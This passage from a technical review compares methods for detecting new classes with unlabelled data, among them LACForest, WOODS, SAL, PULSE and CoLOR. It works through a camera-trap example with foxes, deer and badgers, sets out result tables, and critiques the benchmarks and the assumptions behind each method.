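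For the camera, the best first split separates cell 1 from the rest and lowers the impurity from 0.66 to 0.43. The next split separates cell 2. The tree then stops, because a split must leave labelled animals on both sides and cell 4 has none. The leaf containing cells 3 and 4 has a new-class share of 0.5, compared with 0.57 for cell 2.

The method now labels 40% of the unlabelled pictures "new". It takes all of cell 2 (28%) and fills the other 12% at random from cells 3 and 4. With 1,000 pictures of each kind, cell 2 has 280 pictures labelled "new", 100 foxes and 100 deer. Cell 3 has 400 deer and 60 pictures labelled "new". Cell 4 has 60 pictures, all labelled "new", so the tree can now split it off. The final tree is the best possible rule, even though only 55% of the pictures labelled "new" show badgers.

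This works because the pseudo-labels come from comparing two datasets. A classifier that retrains on its own confident predictions would have labelled the badgers in cell 4 as deer.

The second stage counts examples without adjusting for the sizes of the two datasets, a weakness that the experiments don't reveal. If the operators had 10,000 labelled pictures and 1,000 unlabelled ones, cell 2 would hold 1,000 foxes, 1,000 deer and only 280 pictures labelled "new", and the forest would go back to accepting badgers. Most of Xu and colleagues' tests used 500 labelled examples and 1,000 unlabelled ones, half of which were new. That gives 500 known examples and 500 pseudo-labelled ones, which is the right balance. Anyone with far more labelled than unlabelled data should probably reweight the labelled data first.

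### The neural forest

Trees split poorly on raw pixels, so Xu and colleagues also designed a neural version for images. A network extracts features from each picture, and three trees with 32 leaves each use those features to sort the pictures. At every branch, a picture goes left with some probability and right otherwise, so its probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the probabilities along the path. Sums of these probabilities replace the counts in the formula for the new share. The impurity then changes smoothly with the network's parameters, and ordinary gradient methods can reduce it. The objective also includes a cross-entropy loss on the known classes, which helps the network learn useful features. The batches are fairly large, with 512 labelled and 512 unlabelled pictures, because the leaf shares are estimated separately from each batch.

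An impurity lies between 0 and 1, so this objective cannot go negative, but a network can still minimize it by memorizing the training pictures. If the network sent every labelled picture to one set of leaves and every unlabelled picture to another, it would estimate that the second set contained only new classes. The impurity there would be zero, and the leaves with only labelled pictures would have zero weight. The augmented impurity would then be at its minimum, even though the network would reject every fresh fox and deer. Xu and colleagues use fairly strong weight decay, which makes memorization harder, but the objective itself does not prevent it.

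### Results on tables and images

Xu and colleagues compared LACForest with seven methods on 17 datasets, mostly tables of measurements. Its average accuracy was 0.884, compared with 0.865 for EULAC, 0.829 for Shu and colleagues' method and 0.747 for the Extreme Value Machine. It was significantly better than EULAC on ten datasets and significantly worse on two.

Much of LACForest's lead over EULAC comes from two datasets, a letter-recognition set (0.740 against 0.606) and "drive" (0.853 against 0.784). On the other 15, the average difference is 0.8 percentage points. The AUCs are also close, at 0.957 and 0.950. LACForest is a good choice for tabular data, where forests often do well, but a user who already runs EULAC would often gain little by switching.

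The image experiments used five datasets with six known classes each:

| Dataset | Softmax cutoff | OpenMax | Deep EULAC | Shu and colleagues | Neural LACForest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.883 | 0.888 | 0.960 | 0.978 | 0.984 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.588 | 0.667 | 0.846 | 0.901 | 0.902 |
| Kuzushiji-MNIST | 0.828 | 0.843 | 0.887 | 0.952 | 0.964 |
| SVHN | 0.725 | 0.789 | 0.833 | 0.893 | 0.924 |
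| CIFAR-10 | 0.635 | 0.661 | 0.717 | 0.784 | 0.801 |
| Average | 0.732 | 0.770 | 0.849 | 0.902 | 0.915 |

The three methods that train on unlabelled data beat the two that don't on every dataset. The neural forest's lead over Shu and colleagues' method is much smaller. On CIFAR-10 it is 1.7 points, while the standard deviation of each method's accuracy across the five random choices of hidden classes is three to four points.

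EULAC and Shu and colleagues' method change places between the two sets of experiments. EULAC is ahead by 3.6 points on the 17 datasets and behind by 5.3 on the images. A likely reason is that Xu and colleagues set up each rival as its own paper describes. On small datasets that means kernels for EULAC and a linear model for Shu and colleagues, so the first comparison says more about the two kinds of model than about the two estimates. On images both train the same kind of network, and there the more flexible loss and the penalty seem to be real advantages. (The macro-F1 scores of these two methods on Kuzushiji-MNIST appear to be swapped in Xu and colleagues' paper, so its average macro-F1 scores for images are unreliable.)

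### How the benchmarks flatter the methods

In nearly all these experiments, the researchers take one dataset, hide some of its classes at random, and draw the labelled, unlabelled and test data from it. The class-shift condition then holds by construction. The known digits look the same in all three sets because the same people collected and prepared them. In a real deployment the unlabelled pictures would come from a different season or camera, and the benchmarks don't test how the methods cope with that.

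The experiments also use a conveniently high share of new-class objects. It was 50% on the small datasets and 40% on the image datasets, and Xu and colleagues varied it from 30% to 80%. New classes are often much rarer. Suppose a classifier catches every new object and wrongly rejects 5% of known ones. If 40% of objects are new, 93% of its rejections are correct, but if 1% are new, only about 17% are. Estimating θ is also hard when new objects are that rare.

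Hiding classes at random is also a weak test of how these methods handle difficult new classes. Some pairs of digits are easy to confuse, but a benchmark averages them with many pairs that are easy to tell apart. Vaze and colleagues chose new ImageNet classes by their similarity to the known ones, and the same design would work for testing these methods. For example, hiding one of two similar diseases would be a harder test than hiding a digit.

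The images are at most 32 pixels on a side, and there are only ten classes. The networks learn from scratch, and the largest is a 2014 design. Most current systems would start from a network trained on a very large dataset, whose features should make new objects easier to separate and memorization less likely. None of these three papers tests that, so their accuracies are a poor guide to what the methods could achieve today, and the ranking of the methods could change too.

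On the 17 datasets, Xu and colleagues tested on only 100 objects per run, so each run's accuracy has a standard error of about three percentage points. Averaging 100 runs reduces this noise, but the runs came from ten choices of hidden classes with ten samples each. Runs that share the same hidden classes are not independent, so the significance tests probably overstate how certain the small differences are.

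### Detectors trained on what a system meets in use

Research on out-of-distribution detection uses a similar idea. *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats* (Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues, 2022) uses the unlabelled mixture that a deployed system encounters, termed "wild" data in the paper. Its method, WOODS, trains a network to reject as many unlabelled inputs as possible while rejecting no more than a small, fixed fraction of the labelled examples and keeping its error on the known classes low.

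WOODS uses a limit on false alarms, chosen by the user, instead of θ. It doesn't subtract one loss from another, so it has no negative estimate to correct. For the camera, a limit of 20% leads to the best rule, but a limit of 5% would stop the method from rejecting cell 2. Choosing between them still takes some idea of how common badgers are. A network that memorized the labelled data could also satisfy both constraints while rejecting every unlabelled input.

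*How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2024) presents SAL, which picks out likely outliers from the unlabelled data and trains a second classifier to separate them from the labelled data. For each unlabelled input, SAL computes the gradient, the direction in which the input would change the network's parameters if the network's own prediction were the correct label. It compares this with the average gradient on the labelled data and finds the direction in which the differences are largest. Inputs whose gradients differ most along that direction become the candidate outliers.

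Du and colleagues proved upper bounds on the errors of both steps, and these bounds loosen as new inputs become more like known ones. In the camera example, a badger in cell 2 produces exactly the same gradient as a fox there. An outlier cutoff that leaves 95% of the labelled animals unflagged must leave every animal in cell 2 unflagged, so those badgers never reach the second step.

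## When the proportions of the known classes also change

EULAC, LACForest and Shu and colleagues' method all subtract the known classes from the test data together, assuming they occur in the same proportions as in the labelled data. In practice those proportions often change. For example, foxes may become more common relative to deer from one year to the next, and doctors see far more flu in January than in August.

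Suppose the camera's labelled pictures are still half foxes and half deer, but the test animals are now 48% foxes, 12% deer and 40% badgers. Each species looks the same as before.

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled data | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Test data | 0.384 | 0.28 | 0.096 | 0.24 |
| Test ÷ all labelled | 0.96 | 1.4 | 0.24 | – |
| Test ÷ foxes only | 0.48 | 1.4 | – | – |
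| Test ÷ deer only | – | 1.4 | 0.12 | – |

Only the deer have become scarce, but the smallest ratio of test data to labelled data is 0.24, in cell 3, so the operators wrongly conclude that 24% of the animals are known and 76% are new. When they subtract 0.24 of the labelled data, foxes in cell 1 account for only 0.096 of all test animals, and another 0.288 in that cell are left unexplained. The classifier therefore answers "new" there and rejects every fox, which raises its error from 0.12 to 0.50. The old rule, which accepts cells 1 and 3, would still have an error of 0.12.

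With θ = 0.24, the unbiased risk estimate is 0.14 for the bad rule and 0.34 for the good rule, so cross-validation would also choose the bad rule. Most of the harm comes from the wrong θ. With the correct θ of 0.6, subtraction would leave an impossible −0.144 in cell 3, but the classifier would still pick the best label in every cell.

The last two rows of the table suggest estimating the proportion of each known class separately. Dividing the test distribution by the distribution of foxes alone gives a smallest ratio of 0.48, and dividing it by that of deer alone gives 0.12. Both match the true proportions, which leaves 0.40 for the new class.

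### One share for each known class

Zhang and colleagues allow for such changes with a generalized class-shift condition:

P_te = θ₁·P₁ + … + θ_K·P_K + (1 − θ₁ − … − θ_K)·P_ac.

Here P_k is the distribution of known class k, which must stay the same, and θ_k is that class's share of the test data, which may take any value. The original condition is the special case in which the shares are in the same proportions as in the labelled data.

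The risk formula changes in the same way. Its labelled part becomes a sum over classes, each with its own share:

R(f) = Σ_k θ_k·E_k[L(f(x), k) − L(f(x), ac)] + E_test[L(f(x), ac)],

where E_k is an average over class k. Zhang and colleagues derived it for EULAC's losses, for which the bracket is f_ac(x) − f_k(x) and training remains convex. With the plain error, the old rule gets 20% of foxes and 20% of deer wrong and calls 80% of each "not new". Its estimated error is 0.48 × (0.2 − 0.8) + 0.12 × (0.2 − 0.8) + 0.48 = 0.12, which is correct. The estimate for the rule that rejects every fox is also correct, at 0.50.

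Zhang and colleagues estimate the shares by running the kernel estimator once per known class, comparing that class's labelled examples with all the unlabelled data. Splitting the labelled data need not reduce precision much. For the camera, with 1,000 labelled and 1,000 test pictures, the estimate of the new share has a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for the pooled estimate when the proportions were unchanged. Zhang and colleagues also found that adding up the separate estimates worked as well as the pooled estimate, and sometimes better, even when the proportions of the known classes did not change.

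They tested the correction on MNIST's handwritten digits. Five digits were known, each making up 20% of the labelled data, and the other five made up half of the unlabelled data. They then changed the known digits' proportions by increasing amounts. At the strongest setting, the rarest known digit made up 6% of the known test images and the most common made up 34%.

The experiment compared five methods. LACU-SVM and basic EULAC ignored the change in proportions, and their accuracy fell markedly as the change grew. A third method reweighted the labelled data but learned nothing about the new class from the unlabelled data. A fourth corrected EULAC's classifiers for the known digits but not its classifier for the new class. The fifth used the full formula. It was the most accurate method when the proportions changed strongly and about as accurate as the others when they did not change.

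The test was easier than the camera example because every method that needed the known share got it from the class-by-class estimates. At the strongest setting, a pooled estimate would in the ideal case have been 0.15 instead of 0.5, because it would depend only on the rarest digit. With that estimate, basic EULAC would probably have done much worse.

### When the data determine the shares

Garg and colleagues studied the same situation in 2022 under the name open-set label shift. The proportions of the known classes may change and a new class may appear, but each known class has some labelled examples, and what its examples look like doesn't change. The problem becomes ordinary label shift if no new class appears, as with the pneumonia detector that moves from August to January, and positive-unlabelled learning if there is only one known class.

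Once the shares are known, subtraction gives the new class's distribution and Bayes' rule gives the best classifier. The open question is when the data determine the shares.

In a cell where the new class never appears, the test probability is the sum of the known classes' probabilities weighted by their shares, so each such cell gives an exact equation for the shares. In other cells, a change in the new class's distribution can offset any small change in the shares. Determining K shares takes K independent equations, so at least K cells must contain no new objects, and within those cells no known class's column of probabilities may be a linear combination of the others'. Garg and colleagues call this condition weak positivity and prove that it is necessary whenever every class has a share above zero.

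The new class that looks exactly like foxes violates this condition. Foxes and their lookalikes fill cells 1 and 2, and only deer appear in cell 3, which leaves one equation for the shares of foxes and lookalikes. Any share of foxes from 0 to 70% fits the data.

Weak positivity is not sufficient, however, because nobody knows in advance which cells the new class avoids. Garg and colleagues show this with two known classes, A and B, and five cells:

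| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Class B | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Test data | 0.356 | 0.207 | 0.090 | 0.042 | 0.305 |
| New class if A = 0.30, B = 0.30 | 0.170 | 0.068 | 0 | 0 | 0.763 |
| New class if A = 0.19, B = 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.006 | 0.010 | 0.984 |

Both answers reproduce the test data exactly, and each satisfies weak positivity, with a different pair of empty cells. The new class's share is 40% in one and 31% in the other. Choosing the smallest new class determines the answer under irreducibility, but not here, because a new share of 31% fits with any share of A from 19% to 21%.

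Either of two stronger conditions is sufficient. Strong positivity requires each known class to have a region where no other class, known or new, appears. In the camera example, cell 1 contains only foxes and cell 3 only deer. In a class's own region, the ratio of the test density to that class's density equals the class's share of the test data. Everywhere else the ratio is at least as large, so the smallest ratio gives the share. This condition extends irreducibility to each known class separately.

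Separability instead requires the new class to stay out of every cell that any known class uses. The known classes may overlap one another, as long as their columns are independent. Suppose that a different feature produces these data, with the same 48% foxes, 12% deer and 40% badgers:

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fox falls in | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| A deer falls in | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 |
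| A badger falls in | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Test data | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.40 |

No cell contains only foxes or only deer, but cells 1 and 3 give two equations, 0.7a + 0.2b = 0.36 and 0.1a + 0.6b = 0.12, whose only solution is a = 0.48 and b = 0.12. Cell 2 confirms this, since 0.2 × 0.48 + 0.2 × 0.12 = 0.12. Using the smallest ratio for each class would overestimate both shares, giving 0.51 for foxes and 0.20 for deer, and leave 0.29 for badgers instead of 0.40.

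Neither condition is necessary. Garg and colleagues give a four-cell table that meets neither condition, yet only one of the six possible pairs of empty cells leads to valid shares. Checking every combination is feasible for four cells but not for photographs, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of cells.

### Why solving one problem per class goes wrong

Under strong positivity, a learner can split the task into K positive-unlabelled problems, each treating one known class as the only labelled class and everything else as a single unknown class. Each problem yields the share of its known class, and the new class's share is whatever remains. For classification, the learner trains K two-way classifiers and returns the class with the highest score, or "new" if no score reaches 0.5. *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection*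 had already used this reduction to estimate shares.

The estimated share of each known class tends to be too high, because the region used to estimate it rarely contains only that class. One small overestimate matters little, but the overestimates together lower the estimated new share by their total. On CIFAR-100, Garg and colleagues used 85 known classes and a new share of about 30%, so an average overestimate of 0.35 percentage points per class would reduce the estimated new share to about zero.

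The actual errors were much larger. The estimated shares of the 85 known classes added up to more than 5, although the total cannot exceed 1. The estimated share of new objects was zero, yet the classifiers labelled too many objects as new. They recognised 99% of the new objects but only 23% of the known ones, because an object counts as new whenever all 85 classifiers reject it.

### How PULSE works

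Garg and colleagues' own method, PULSE, uses the class-by-class estimates only to compare the known classes with one another. It then solves a single positive-unlabelled problem for the new class:

1. Set aside part of the data, and train an ordinary closed-set classifier on the rest of the labelled examples.
2. For each known class, apply best bin estimation to the classifier's score for that class, using the data set aside. For the camera, this ideally gives 0.48 for foxes and 0.12 for deer.
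3. Rescale these numbers to add up to one, here 0.8 and 0.2. If every estimate were 10% too high, the rescaling would remove the error completely.
4. Resample the labelled data to match. The camera's labelled data become (0.64, 0.20, 0.16, 0), and the ratio of test data to labelled data is now 0.6 in both cell 1 and cell 3.
5. Treat the resampled data as one known class. Estimate its share and train a network to give each object a probability d(x) of being known.
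6. Give "new" the probability 1 − d(x), and divide d(x) among the known classes according to the closed-set classifier's probabilities, reweighted for the new proportions.

In cell 2, d is 0.12/0.28, or 0.43. The closed-set classifier gives foxes and deer 50% each, but among known animals foxes are now 1.6 times as common as in the labelled data, and deer are only 0.4 times as common. The final probabilities are 0.34 for fox, 0.09 for deer and 0.57 for "new", which exactly match the true probabilities.

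Step 5 uses the combined method from Garg and colleagues (2021), which alternates best bin estimation with retraining to limit memorization. Before each pass through the data, its training rule, conditional value ignoring risk (CVIR), ranks the unlabelled objects by their loss under the label "new", drops the fraction θ with the highest loss, and trains on the rest as if they were all new.

In the camera example, CVIR discards all the pictures in cells 1 and 3 (0.48 of the test data) and 0.12 of the 0.28 in cell 2. It keeps the remaining 0.16 in cell 2 and the 0.24 in cell 4. The amounts it keeps are correct for badgers, although some of the pictures it keeps from cell 2 show foxes or deer.

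The 2021 version weights the labelled and the remaining unlabelled data by θ and 1 − θ, but the pseudocode for PULSE weights them equally. Equal weights would make the network classify too many objects as new when new objects are rare, so implementations of PULSE for a rare new class should probably use the original weights.

Garg and colleagues proved that CVIR finds the best classifier when the data are two bell-shaped clouds truncated to leave a gap between them, the classifier is linear, θ is known and the starting point is better than guessing. They note that on other data without overlap, CVIR can get stuck with the classifier maximally uncertain about some known objects. In a simulation with 1,000 measurements per object and 500 training objects, a plain labelled-against-unlabelled classifier, the unbiased loss and the clipped loss all got worse as training continued, while CVIR stayed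 accurate. CVIR did best after an initial period of plain training.

PULSE's weakest point may be the closed-set classifier, which is trained without the new class. Suppose the camera's operators use the simple model that gave the badgers in cell 4 higher "deer" scores than any actual deer. Every cutoff that includes the deer in cell 3 then also includes those badgers, and the estimate for deer becomes 0.336/0.8 = 0.42 instead of 0.12. After rescaling and resampling, the smallest ratio is 0.26, so the estimated new share is 74%. The final classifier again rejects every fox, with an error of 0.50. PULSE works only if the examples with the highest scores for each class are almost all real members of that class, and this depends on the classifier as well as the data.

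If the scores do meet that demand, Garg and colleagues prove that the total error in the estimated shares is at most proportional to

√(K³/n) + √(K²/m),

apart from a logarithmic factor, with n labelled and m unlabelled examples. Keeping the same guarantee with twice as many known classes therefore takes about eight times as many labelled examples and four times as many unlabelled ones.

### Results on seven datasets

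Garg and colleagues tested PULSE on photographs, newsgroup posts, mouse cells, breast tumours and skin diseases. They chose the new classes at random and randomly split each known class between the labelled and unlabelled data, so that the proportions of the known classes differed between the two.

Its main competitors were methods for open-set domain adaptation, which moves a classifier to a new setting where the known classes may look different and new classes may appear. These methods typically try to make the network represent labelled and unlabelled data similarly, then reject objects using a cutoff on uncertainty or a similar rule. The table gives the accuracy (in percent) of the best of these methods, of the K separate problems and of PULSE, followed by the absolute error in the estimated new share.

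| Dataset | Known classes | New share | Accuracy: adaptation | Accuracy: K problems | Accuracy: PULSE | Share error: K problems | Share error: PULSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 9 | 0.22 | 70.4 | 83.6 | 86.1 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| CIFAR-100 | 85 | 0.30 | 47.3 | 36.3 | 63.4 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Entity30 (photographs) | 24 | 0.39 | 42.2 | 50.7 | 58.0 | 0.39 | 0.05 |
| Newsgroups | 16 | 0.37 | 43.4 | 52.1 | 62.2 | 0.37 | 0.06 |
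| Tabula Muris (mouse cells) | 28 | 0.64 | 76.5 | 85.9 | 87.8 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| BreakHis (tumours) | 6 | 0.27 | 71.5 | 75.6 | 79.1 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| DermNet (skin diseases) | 18 | 0.31 | 43.8 | 46.0 | 48.9 | 0.31 | 0.04 |

PULSE had the highest accuracy on every dataset. According to the paper's abstract, it beats domain adaptation by 10 to 25 percentage points, but in the table its lead over the best such method is 5 to 19 points, with the smallest gains on the two medical datasets. PULSE's estimate of the new class's share was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.25 for the K separate problems. On four datasets, the error from the K problems equals the new class's whole share, so the estimate there was zero.

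The domain adaptation methods were at a disadvantage because they address a harder problem, in which the known classes may change their appearance, and because they ran with default settings. On CIFAR-10, four of the five scored below the 67.1% of a closed-set classifier, which never predicts "new". Choosing the best possible cutoff raised the best of the five only from 70.4% to 75.6%, so poor tuning explains a small part of the gap.

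Simpler methods sometimes did better than PULSE. On CIFAR-100, a classifier trained to separate labelled from unlabelled data, with no correction for changed proportions, estimated the new class's share more accurately (an error of 0.05 against 0.08). When Garg and colleagues moved more CIFAR-10 classes into the new class, raising its share to 58%, solving K separate problems gave 89.9% accuracy and PULSE only 83.7%. With few known classes, the separate problems have few errors to add up, so this simpler reduction is a reasonable choice.

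Better features also helped, though the gain varied by dataset. Starting from a network pretrained on unlabelled ImageNet pictures raised PULSE's accuracy on Entity30 from 58.0% to 72.4% and cut the error in its estimated share of new-class examples to 0.002. Entity30 is itself a subset of ImageNet, so the pretraining may have included pictures of the "new" classes. On CIFAR-100, similar pretraining raised PULSE's accuracy only from 63.4% to 67.3%.

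All these experiments keep each known class looking the same in both sets of data, and strong positivity no longer suffices when that fails.

### Data without pure regions

Liu and colleagues, who proposed the density-ratio model, object that nobody can enforce PULSE's conditions in practice and that many ordinary distributions violate them. If the classes are normally distributed, for example, no region is completely free of any class, so neither strong positivity nor separability can hold exactly.

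A nearly pure region is often good enough in practice, but in Liu and colleagues' simulation the new class lay only about 1.7 standard deviations from two of the three known ones. The table compares the true shares with PULSE's average estimates over 1,000 repetitions, when the known classes were equally common in the labelled data:

| | True share | PULSE's average estimate | Relative bias |
|---|---|---|---|
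| One known class | 0.20 | 0.225 | +12.5% |
| Another known class | 0.20 | 0.190 | −5% |
| New class | 0.40 | 0.424 | +6% |

These estimates leave about 0.16 for the remaining known class, whose true share was also 0.20, so the largest bias is probably in the class that the published table omits. Changing the proportions of the labelled classes barely affected the bias, which suggests that the overlap caused it.

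PULSE's error here still comes mostly from variation between samples rather than bias. The typical error in its estimate of the new class's share was 0.10, while the average estimate was off by 0.024. On data that fitted its model exactly, the density-ratio method produced a classifier about 7% more accurate than PULSE's.

On the phone-price data, PULSE estimated the new share well but assigned about 60% of the known phones to the most expensive known price range, the one next to the new class, when the true figure was a third. A closed-set classifier that has learned "more memory means more expensive" probably scores the new, top-priced phones highest for the range just below them, as the simple camera model did with badgers and deer. Ordered classes do not always cause such large errors in the new share, however. When Garg and colleagues trained PULSE on faces from seven age groups and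 added people over 70 as the new class, its estimate of their share was off by only 0.01.

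## When the known classes also look different

PULSE and the class-by-class estimators require images of a known class, such as foxes, to look the same at test time as in the labelled data. But those images can change, for example when animals grow winter coats or a hospital buys a new scanner.

The camera has its original mix of 30% foxes, 30% deer and 40% badgers. The labelled pictures were taken in summer. At test time the foxes have winter coats, with half of them in cell 1 and half in cell 2. Deer and badgers look the same as before.

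| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled (summer) foxes | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Winter foxes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Labelled deer | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Test data | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Test ÷ labelled foxes | 0.19 | 1.85 | – | – |
| Test ÷ labelled deer | – | 1.85 | 0.30 | – |

The smallest ratios are 0.19 for foxes and 0.30 for deer. The deer estimate is right, but the fox estimate is 11 points too low, so the class-by-class method gives 51% new animals instead of 40%. The extra 11 points come from winter foxes in cell 2.

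The unbiased risk estimate is also wrong. In cell 2, "new" and "fox" are now almost equally good answers, giving the whole rule true errors of 0.21 and 0.22. With the estimated shares, the formula gives 0.10 and 0.33. With the true shares, the first estimate is even further off, at 0.03, because the formula still puts only a fifth of foxes in cell 2.

### Why the data cannot settle cell 2

Nothing in the test data contradicts the belief that foxes look the same as in summer. At least three accounts, all with 30% deer that look the same as before, fit the data exactly:

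| Account | Foxes | Share of foxes in cell 2 | New animals | Share of new animals in cell 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter coats (the truth) | 30% | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| No winter coats | 19% | 20% | 51% | 53% |
| Stronger winter coats | 46% | 67% | 24% | 0% |

A fox that looks different and an animal of a new species both add to the 0.37 in cell 2. More unlabelled pictures would make that figure more precise but wouldn't separate the two kinds of animal. A person could tell them apart by looking at the pictures. If the operators trust their view of the other three cells, they could label 100 random test pictures from cell 2 and estimate the badgers' share of all test pictures to within about four percentage points.

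Suppose that all the badgers fall in cell 4, so the test data become (0.15, 0.21, 0.24, 0.40). If badgers never appear where labelled animals did, and no fox or deer enters cell 4, then the badgers' share is the fraction of test pictures in cell 4, which is 40% whatever the foxes' coats look like. The class-by-class method still gives 51%, because the ratios in cells 1 and 3 haven't changed, so a learner needs a different method as well as these assumptions.

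Even then, the data are consistent with any mixture of foxes and deer among the known animals in cell 2, so foxes could make up anywhere from 15% to 36% of the test animals.

### Background shift and an impossibility result

*Birds of an Odd Feather* (Wald and Saria, 2023) describes a case from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. A Michigan hospital turned off a tool that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening complication, after it began to raise too many alarms. Patients with COVID-19 were a new group, but the other patients had changed as well. Early on, only people with urgent needs came, and those with planned surgery returned later.

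Chaudhari, Wald and Saria, in *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift*, use the term background shift for any change in the distribution of the known classes between training and use. It covers changes in their proportions, in how they look, or in both. They make two assumptions:

- Support overlap: known objects in the test data appear only where known objects could already appear in training. A winter fox may move from cell 1 to cell 2, where summer foxes also occurred, but not to the empty cell 4.
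- Separability: some classifier in the family under consideration can tell new objects from known ones without error.

Garg and colleagues had proved that strong positivity, a pure region for each known class, is enough when only the proportions change. Chaudhari and colleagues prove that it is not enough under background shift. Their proof uses four cells and can be retold with the camera. Suppose that 99% of labelled foxes fall in cell 1 and 1% in cell 4, while 99% of labelled deer fall in cell 2 and 1% in cell 3. In the test data, half the pictures fall in cell 3 and half in cell 4. Two worlds produce these data:

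1. The foxes and deer have all moved to cell 3, and the animals in cell 4 are new.
2. The foxes and deer have all moved to cell 4, and the animals in cell 3 are new.

Strong positivity holds in both worlds, because no new animal enters cell 1 or cell 2. The labelled and unlabelled data are also the same in both. But the new and known animals swap places, so any rule that separates them with 10% error in one world has 90% error in the other. So no algorithm can guarantee a lower error than a coin toss. The class-by-class method would find cells 1 and 2 empty and classify every animal as new, although only half are.

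Read literally, the published separability condition requires only that a classifier can separate new from known objects in the test data. Both worlds in this example meet it, so the guarantee needs the stricter form that Wald and Saria state, in which the new class never appears where the training data do.

The lemma's example is extreme, because looks that were very rare in training become the only ones. Wald and Saria limit exactly this. Their "scarcity of unicorns" assumption puts a ceiling on how common a rare kind of known object can become. Under it they bound the error of a new-class detector by

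max(0, new share − fraction of test objects flagged) + θ × (fraction of training objects flagged + D).

Here D depends on the groups of known objects that the classifiers can pick out and that are no more common in training than the flagged objects. It is twice the largest change in any such group's frequency between training and use.

For the winter camera with the original badgers, a rule that flags only cell 4 has a bound of 0.40 − 0.24 = 0.16, which equals the share of badgers it misses in cell 2. A rule that flags cells 2 and 4 has a bound of 0.6 × (0.20 + 0.30) = 0.30, while its true error is 0.21. The learner cannot compute D without labels from the test data, so the assumption has to come from knowledge of the subject.

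### How CoLOR finds the new class

The first two quantities in the bound suggest flagging as many test objects as possible while flagging almost no training objects, which is the same rule that WOODS uses. Wald and Saria built a first version, called CoNoC. Chaudhari and colleagues extended it to several known classes and large networks, and called the result CoLOR.

In practice, maximizing the number of flagged test objects directly works badly. Most test objects are known, so a network that tries to flag them all learns from wrong labels. Training objects really are known, which makes them a safer thing to fit. Wald and Saria therefore reverse the roles, and CoLOR does the same:

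1. Choose a list of candidate new shares. Chaudhari and colleagues use ten values from 2% to 45%.
2. Train one network with a shared set of features. One output layer sorts the known classes, and each candidate share has its own output that scores newness.
3. Train each newness output to flag as few training objects as possible while flagging at least its candidate share of the test objects. (One of the published formulas has this inequality the wrong way round.)
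4. On data set aside from training, drop every output that flags 1% or more of the training objects. Of the rest, keep the one that flags the most test objects.

When all the badgers are in cell 4, an output that flags that cell flags 40% of the test pictures and no labelled ones. An output with a target of 45% would have to flag part of cell 2, including some labelled animals, so step 4 would drop it. If 40% of the badgers still fell in cell 2, CoLOR would miss them and flag only 24% of the test pictures. Here it finds too few new objects, while the class-by-class method finds too many.

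The simpler alternative is a discriminator, a classifier that learns to tell training data from test data and treats the objects that look most like test data as new. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, it would also pick cell 4, the only cell with no training pictures. A more limited model can pick a different cell. Suppose it can flag only one cell, and the training and test sets are the same size. It then picks the cell with the largest excess of test pictures over training pictures.

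When 40% of the animals are badgers, that excess is 0.40 in cell 4 and 0.01 in cell 2, so the discriminator picks cell 4. When 5% are badgers, with foxes and deer equally common, the excess is 0.05 in cell 4 and 0.13 in cell 2, because winter foxes are concentrated in cell 2. The discriminator then flags cell 2 and misses every badger. It switches from cell 4 to cell 2 when badgers fall below about 11%. CoLOR cannot flag cell 2, whatever the share of badgers, because a fifth of the training pictures lie there.

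Chaudhari and colleagues prove a similar result for linear models with more measurements than examples. The known class shifts in one direction, and the new class lies in another. Under their conditions, the discriminator's AUC is below 0.5, worse than guessing, while the constrained rule's is above 0.9. The conditions are narrow, because with training and test sets of equal size, the new class must make up less than 0.2% of the test set, and the test set must have at least 65,536 examples. The theorem covers the direct version of the rule, which separates the test examples as widely as possible, not the reversed version that CoLOR uses.

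Their simulation is closer to practice, with 2,000 training examples and a new class that makes up 15% of the test data. When the new class was at a right angle to the direction of the shift, CoLOR had an AUC of 0.94 and the discriminator 0.51. CoLOR's AUC fell to 0.88 at 45 degrees, 0.69 at 22.5 degrees and 0.29 at about 11 degrees. When a new class differs from the old ones in nearly the same way as the shifted known objects do, CoLOR usually ranks the shifted known objects as newer than the new ones.

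### Results on scenes, small photographs and reviews

Chaudhari and colleagues tested CoLOR on three datasets, each with a change in the mix inside the known classes:

- SUN397 contains photographs of places. Indoor categories were known, and the mix of subtypes within them, such as bakeries and banquet halls, changed. The new class was a kind of outdoor scene.
- CIFAR-100 contains small photographs. The known classes were sea mammals, flowers, fishes and birds, again with a changing mix of subtypes. New classes included rockets and butterflies.
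- Amazon Reviews contains texts sorted by product category. The share of positive reviews changed, and the new class was an extra product category.

Besides AUC, they report average precision, which measures how often a "new" flag is correct, averaged over all thresholds. Random guessing scores about the share of objects that are new, or 0.07 when 7% are new. Their third measure, the open-set classification rate, combines how well a method classifies objects from known classes with how well it avoids assigning new objects to those classes.

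| | SUN397 | CIFAR-100 | Amazon Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| New share | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| AUC: PULSE | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| AUC: discriminator | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| AUC: CoLOR | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Average precision: PULSE | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Average precision: discriminator | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
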